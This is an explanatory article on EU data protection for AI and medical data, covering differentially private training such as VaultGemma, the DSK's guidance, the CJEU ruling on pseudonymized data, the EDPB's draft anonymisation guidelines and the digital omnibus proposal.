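The AnoMed team accepts that nobody can always tell whether anonymization has succeeded. It wants to copy a system from software security, in which a central office watches for new risks and independent researchers try to break the protection. This could work in the planned European Health Data Space, where researchers analyse pseudonymized data only in secure environments and an operator can still withdraw access.

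At a discussion in Berlin covered in heise online's *European Data Protection Day*, Fabian Prasser of the Charité hospital said that anonymization is usually impractical in medical research because the results are meant to benefit individual patients. Dennis Kraft, from Google's anonymization team, warned that sensitive data stay sensitive even when nobody can attribute them directly to a person. He too recommended secure environments with controlled access.

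### What private training costs

Developers can also build differential privacy into training itself. They cap how much each training example can contribute to an update of the model's parameters, then add random noise to the sum of the contributions before applying it. The cap keeps any single example from having much influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same mixture of text as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. When it came out, it was the largest openly available model trained this way. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, both trained without differential privacy.

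| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (simple science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used an older design and training method than Gemma 3. The largest loss is in general knowledge, as one would expect, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one passage, whether it contains a private phone number or an obscure historical fact. A newer paper, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private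 Language Models* (2026), treats the problem as a tradeoff between privacy and hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as facts. Some of those falsehoods are about real people, so private training could protect people from exposure and still harm them through errors.

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization by giving each model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches for VaultGemma, but some for every ordinary Gemma model. The newer ordinary models memorized less than the older ones, so other changes in training also reduce memorization.

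The formal guarantee, an ε of at most 2, applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to a person. Someone who appears in hundreds of news articles therefore doesn't have that guarantee for the articles combined. Some documents entered the training data as many as seven times, and for text repeated that often ε could be as high as 14.

A cheaper option is to use differential privacy only in fine-tuning, when an existing model is trained further for a particular task. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal data from its original training. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, however, differential privacy would still protect the patients for whom the hospital is responsible. VaultGemma's results are of little use for estimating how much accuracy the hospital's model would lose, since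 a model that sorts scans does not need general knowledge.

### The DSK's guidance on training data

The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) includes several of these techniques in its 2025 guidance for makers and developers of AI systems, *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung*, which Hansen's office helped write. The DSK divides a system's life into four phases (design, development, introduction, and operation with monitoring) and applies seven protection goals in each: the three classic security goals, the three that Hansen, Jensen and Rost added to them, and data minimization.

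Most of the advice on training data concerns the design phase. Developers need a legal basis for training on personal data, and if they use a public data set, they must make sure that it was not compiled in an obviously unlawful way. The DSK's examples of warning signs are a leak from the dark web and a file that gives the exact home and work locations of thousands of people without naming a legal basis. The DSK does not address the legal questions raised by automated collection from the web, the source of much of the text used to train language models, but it says that developers must not collect data from sites that clearly object to such use, for example in a robots.txt file.

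As in 2019, the DSK asks developers to consider synthetic or anonymized data. They should also check whether anyone could re-identify people from such data. If two methods perform about equally well, developers should choose the one that needs less personal data. The DSK recommends starting with a small data set, enlarging it only if necessary and deleting what is no longer needed. A year of birth is better than a full date of birth. If the law forbids the use of a sensitive attribute, developers may not infer it from data that seems harmless.

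The DSK also wants developers who have to inform people that they have collected their data to wait a reasonable time before training, so that people can exercise their rights first. It says developers should prefer models that they can quickly retrain without a particular person's data, and use unlearning only after checking that it works in their case. The DSK recommends differential privacy, among other measures, to guard against the extraction of training data, but does not specify a value for ε, although the Apple case shows that the protection depends on it.

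### Should the law bind manufacturers?

Article 25 GDPR requires data protection by design only from controllers. A town that buys software to manage its residents' records is a controller, but the software's maker usually is not. Under Recital 78, makers should merely be "encouraged" to take data protection into account. In the report Hansen issued as commissioner, the ULD calls the exclusion of makers the GDPR's "Webfehler", a flaw in the weave. The town is responsible for a design it did not choose, and may struggle to get the information it needs to show that it complies.

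This gap is narrower for AI than for other software. The DSK points out that makers and developers are usually controllers themselves during design and development, so the GDPR already applies when they train on personal data. The problem arises when another organization uses the system, because that organization becomes responsible but can comply only if the developer has built the system to allow it.

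Hansen's office wants to give manufacturers duties of their own, modelled on two newer EU laws. The AI Act imposes design duties on providers of AI systems. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, requires makers of connectable products to build in security, limit the data processed to what the product needs, and document how they do this. Under a similar rule in the GDPR, buyers could expect to be able to use any product on the market lawfully. They would also receive, in a standard form, much of the information they need for their own records and risk assessments. The DSK has called for this for years, and Germany's federal and state governments have now agreed to press for it in the EU.

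Industry objects to the overall burden. At the Berlin discussion, Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom said, "If we have to mitigate every risk, we really can't do much." According to heise online, she added that small and medium-sized companies struggle most with legal uncertainty, while large corporations have the resources to deal with it. She was speaking about data protection requirements in general, not about this proposal, which would relieve small companies that buy software but burden those that make it. The ULD replies that manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act would have little extra documentation to write. That may be true, but redesigning a product can cost far more than documenting it.

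### The fines for three banks

In 2025 Hansen's office, the ULD, fined three banks in Schleswig-Holstein more than €250,000 in total, most of the amount it imposed in fines that year. The banks had given an outside company several thousand customer records to develop models that predict which customers might want which products. The company analysed payments, basic customer details and data about the areas where customers lived, and sent the banks its results. The banks stopped before sending any advertising because another state's data protection authority had issued a warning. The ULD fined them for the analysis itself, which had no legal basis. In particular, the customers had not given valid consent.

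The ULD does not mention pseudonymization in its account of the case, so it is unclear whether the company received names or codes. Using codes would not have made the analysis lawful. The banks wanted to advertise to individual customers, so they had to link each prediction back to a person, and the data therefore remained personal for them. Pseudonymization is a safeguard for how an organization processes data, but the organization still needs a legal basis under Article 6 GDPR for each purpose, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

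Safeguards can influence that decision. For example, good protection counts in an organization's favour when it relies on a legitimate interest. In *Handreichung Anonymisierung*, a guide for public administrations, Becker (2025) notes that training an AI system may be unlawful with personal data but lawful with anonymized data. The banks might have been able to develop their models this way, provided they had a legal basis for anonymizing the records. But to predict what a particular customer might buy, they would still have had to run that customer's data through the model, which would also have required a legal basis.

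## The dispute over when pseudonymized data are personal data (2025–2026)

The three banks had to know which customer each prediction was about, but a developer that only wants to train a model usually doesn't need to know whose records it is using. It can train a model to predict which patients are likely to develop complications from records that carry a code instead of a name, while the hospital that supplied them keeps the key. If these records are personal data for the developer, it must have a legal basis for the training, inform the patients and answer their requests for access or erasure. If they are not, the GDPR does not apply to anything the developer does with them.

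In draft guidelines on pseudonymization in January 2025, the EDPB treated coded data as personal if anyone was reasonably likely to be able to combine them with the key, even if different parties held the data and the key. That September, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether coded data are personal depends on who holds them.

### The ruling in C-413/23 P

The case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority that winds up failing banks. After dealing with the failure of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed comments about the bank's valuation to Deloitte, the consultancy that had prepared the valuation. Each comment carried an alphanumeric code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names.

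Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled this decision because the EDPS had not examined whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set the General Court's judgment aside. It held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse each comment. It also held that the duty to inform depends on whether the organization collecting the data can identify people at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

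But the Court rejected the EDPS's broader argument that coded data remain personal as long as a key exists. In her June 2026 lecture, Hansen summarizes the ruling as saying that pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person, and that no general answer is possible for recipients. The Court did not have to decide whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte, so it set out tests but gave no example of data that pass them.

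### Hansen's tests, applied to a hospital

Hansen's slides list what matters for a recipient. In this invented example, a hospital gives an AI developer 20,000 coded patient records with years of birth, postcode areas, diagnoses, laboratory values and admission dates. The developer wants to train its own model.

| Test | The records are personal data for the developer if, for example, |
|---|---|
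| Access to the key | it also maintains the hospital's patient database |
| Ability to undo the safeguards | the hospital computed the codes from insurance numbers with a known hash function, so the developer can try every number |
| Matching with other data | a newspaper named the victim of an accident, and only one record fits the injuries and the date |
| Legal means against third parties | it can require the hospital to name patients, perhaps after a safety alert |
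| Onward transfer | it may pass the records to an insurer that has the same admission dates with names |

The test of legal means comes from earlier judgments. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court treated dynamic IP addresses as personal data for a website's operator if the operator had legal means of identifying the people behind them, even if it did not hold their names itself. After a cyberattack, for instance, the operator could turn to the authorities, who could obtain the subscriber's name from the internet provider.

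Matching is the hardest risk to rule out. A record with dozens of laboratory values and dates can be as distinctive as a list of Netflix ratings, although an attacker needs an outside source that contains some of the same facts. Genetic data increase the risk. Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'* that even if a hospital keeps patients' relatives from receiving a data set, the relatives' genetic information may help someone else identify a patient in it.

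Matching can also be very simple, as in a complaint described in the ULD's 2026 report. A funeral speaker advertised her services on social media with a picture of a coffin that showed the dead person's first name and surname initial. She added a relative's thank-you letter, signed in the same way, and named the small town where the funeral took place. A family member asked her to delete the post and complained to the ULD when she did not.

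The ULD found that the speaker had tried to anonymize the information but had failed, because readers could combine the details and identify the family. Each detail might have been harmless in a large city, or to a reader who did not know the family. The GDPR does not protect the dead, but the post also contained information about living relatives, so the speaker needed a legal basis. The relative had not consented, and when the ULD balanced the speaker's interest in advertising against the family's interests, it gave weight to the sensitivity of a bereavement. The speaker removed the post after the ULD explained the law to her.

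Onward transfer is a particular problem for AI developers because many publish or license the models they train. If a model has memorized a patient's record, releasing the model also releases the record. To rely on the ruling, a developer would therefore have to protect the records and test its model for memorization.

Even if the developer passes every test, the records remain personal data for the hospital. The hospital needs a legal basis for sharing them and must tell patients about recipients like the developer when it collects their data. Patients can still ask the hospital to erase their records, but the GDPR would not require the developer to delete its copy.

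### The EDPB's guidelines

In her slides, Hansen announced a successor to the 2014 opinion on anonymization for "about 2026". The EDPB adopted a draft on 7 July, a month after her lecture. Berlin's data protection authority took a leading part in writing it, according to BlnBDI's *Neue Leitlinien zur Anonymisierung von Daten veröffentlicht* (2026). Hansen's office contributes through a working group of the German authorities, which gave the EDPB's technical experts material on anonymization and pseudonymization.

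The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follow the Court in judging anonymity separately for each organization. In one example, which closely resembles the case above, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the data are personal for the institute depends on what the institute can do.

If the recipient works on the hospital's behalf, however, the data are personal for both of them as long as the hospital can identify patients. Otherwise organizations could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing. A developer that trains a model on the hospital's instructions therefore handles personal data even if it could never identify a patient, while a developer that trains its own model on the same records may not be handling personal data. For the same reason, the company that analysed the three banks'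 customers could not have relied on codes to make the data non-personal if it was working on the banks' instructions.

The EDPB warns against judging identification unlikely because a recipient lacks motivation, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident. A legal ban on re-identification counts in favour of anonymity unless there is evidence that the people concerned would ignore it. A contractual ban carries less weight and can only complement technical measures, since the parties can change or disregard a contract. The hospital therefore cannot make its records anonymous merely by having the developer promise not to look for names.

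The draft turns the three risks identified in 2014 (singling out, linkability and inference) into criteria called *No Record Isolation*, *No Linkage* and *No Inference*. *No Inference* rules out only conclusions that are meaningful and specific to an individual. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail one, someone has to examine whether the failure makes a person identifiable.

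A program can usually check for unique records using only the data, but it cannot settle the other two criteria that way. In another of the EDPB's examples, a research institute has a table that someone could link to particular patients if they knew who was in it. The institute has to consider who might see the table, including its own staff, hackers, government agencies and anyone who receives it by mistake. It concludes that relatives and others who know who is in the table are extremely unlikely to see it. No algorithm can establish this from the table, because it depends on the institute's security and on what other people know.

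This approach follows the law closely but makes mistakes easier. The EDPB acknowledges that an organization may wrongly consider data anonymous because it does not know what someone else can do. The EDPB therefore offers a simplified approach that ignores differences between recipients. An organization that uses it may treat some anonymous data as personal, which is the safer error for the people concerned.

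*No Inference* also applies to AI models and synthetic data, because someone may prompt a model with what they know about a person to learn something new. To tell a leak from general knowledge, the EDPB suggests comparing the data produced with the person's record included and with it left out. A conclusion about the person relies on the record if it follows only from the first version, and comes from patterns in the wider population if it follows equally from both. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. Developers cannot retrain a large model for every person, but they can test samples.

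The same reasoning excludes some harms. The EDPB describes a bank that learns from anonymized loan records which kinds of customers tend not to repay, and then classifies a new applicant as high risk. This classification does not make the records personal data, because the applicant was never in them. The draft thus does not address Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff's concern about what people can do with an anonymous model.

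The EDPB also expects re-identification to become easier. Most known techniques already run on ordinary hardware, and AI agents will probably make them cheaper and find scattered public information faster. If identification becomes likely enough, the data become personal again and whoever holds them is accountable for using them.

Public consultation on the anonymization guidelines ended on 30 October 2026, and no final version is known. It is unconfirmed whether the EDPB has completed its guidelines on pseudonymization. The 2025 draft's passage on separately held keys would need revision because it does not distinguish between recipients as the Court now does.

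### The proposed new definition

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under the new wording, information would not be personal data for an organization that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. It also would not become personal data for that organization merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. The proposal would also let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymized data are no longer personal data for certain organizations.

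The Commission presented this as a clarification based on the Court's case law. The ULD accepts that this may have been the intention but considers the drafting a failure because the definition does not match the Court's statements. The difference is clearest when data are passed on. If the developer gives its coded records to the insurer that can match them with names, the ruling treats the records as identifiable for the transfer and for the insurer's use of them, and the EDPB concludes that they also become personal data for the developer. Under the proposal, the developer could argue that the insurer's ability to identify people does not make the records personal data for the developer. A defender of the proposal might reply that "potential" refers only to hypothetical recipients, but a developer can hardly know during training who will later receive its data or model.

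The ULD also fears that the Court's judgments on the current definition might no longer apply to a new one, in which case the courts would have to rebuild part of the case law. This objection would apply even if the new definition summarized the ruling accurately, because lawyers would argue over whether the new words meant the same as the old ones. Judgments on other parts of the GDPR would be unaffected. The ULD would rather discuss improvements in the Commission's "digital fitness check", a broader review of EU digital law, where it also wants to discuss manufacturers' duties and the protection of children's data.

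The case for a narrower concept of personal data is serious. A recipient that cannot identify anyone can do little with a request for access, so the GDPR may impose paperwork on it without helping the people in the data. In *Context Is Not a Loophole*, digidata calls much of civil society's first response to the ruling and the omnibus "politically understandable, but legally poor", and argues that if the law makes anonymization for a particular recipient too unattractive, organizations will go on using personal data under heavier and less transparent arrangements. This is a good reason to accept the Court's approach, under which a hospital and a developer already benefit from keeping the key out of the developer's reach, but a weaker reason to relax the rule on onward transfer, because the risk to patients returns when the data are passed on.

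The member states did not adopt the Commission's definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the current definition and add an amendment on standards for pseudonymization. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv expressed disappointment with the Council's position as a whole, accusing the Council of retreating from simplification and saying the omnibus had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

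The European Parliament also has to agree. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which rates them on privacy. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus* on the news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned, and there is no known report of a final agreement since. The proposal therefore appears to be pending in December 2026, leaving the existing definition and the Court's ruling in force. A separate amendment to the AI Act, also part of the Commission's omnibus plans, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not change the GDPR's definition of personal data.

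The rules for AI training could change even if the definition stays the same. The Commission also proposed a provision confirming that developers can rely on a legitimate interest when they train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards and a right to object. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticizes the Council's position for opening up personal data for AI training while weakening data protection. A developer relying on such a provision would have less need to show that its training data were anonymous, but the people in the data would keep their rights under the GDPR.
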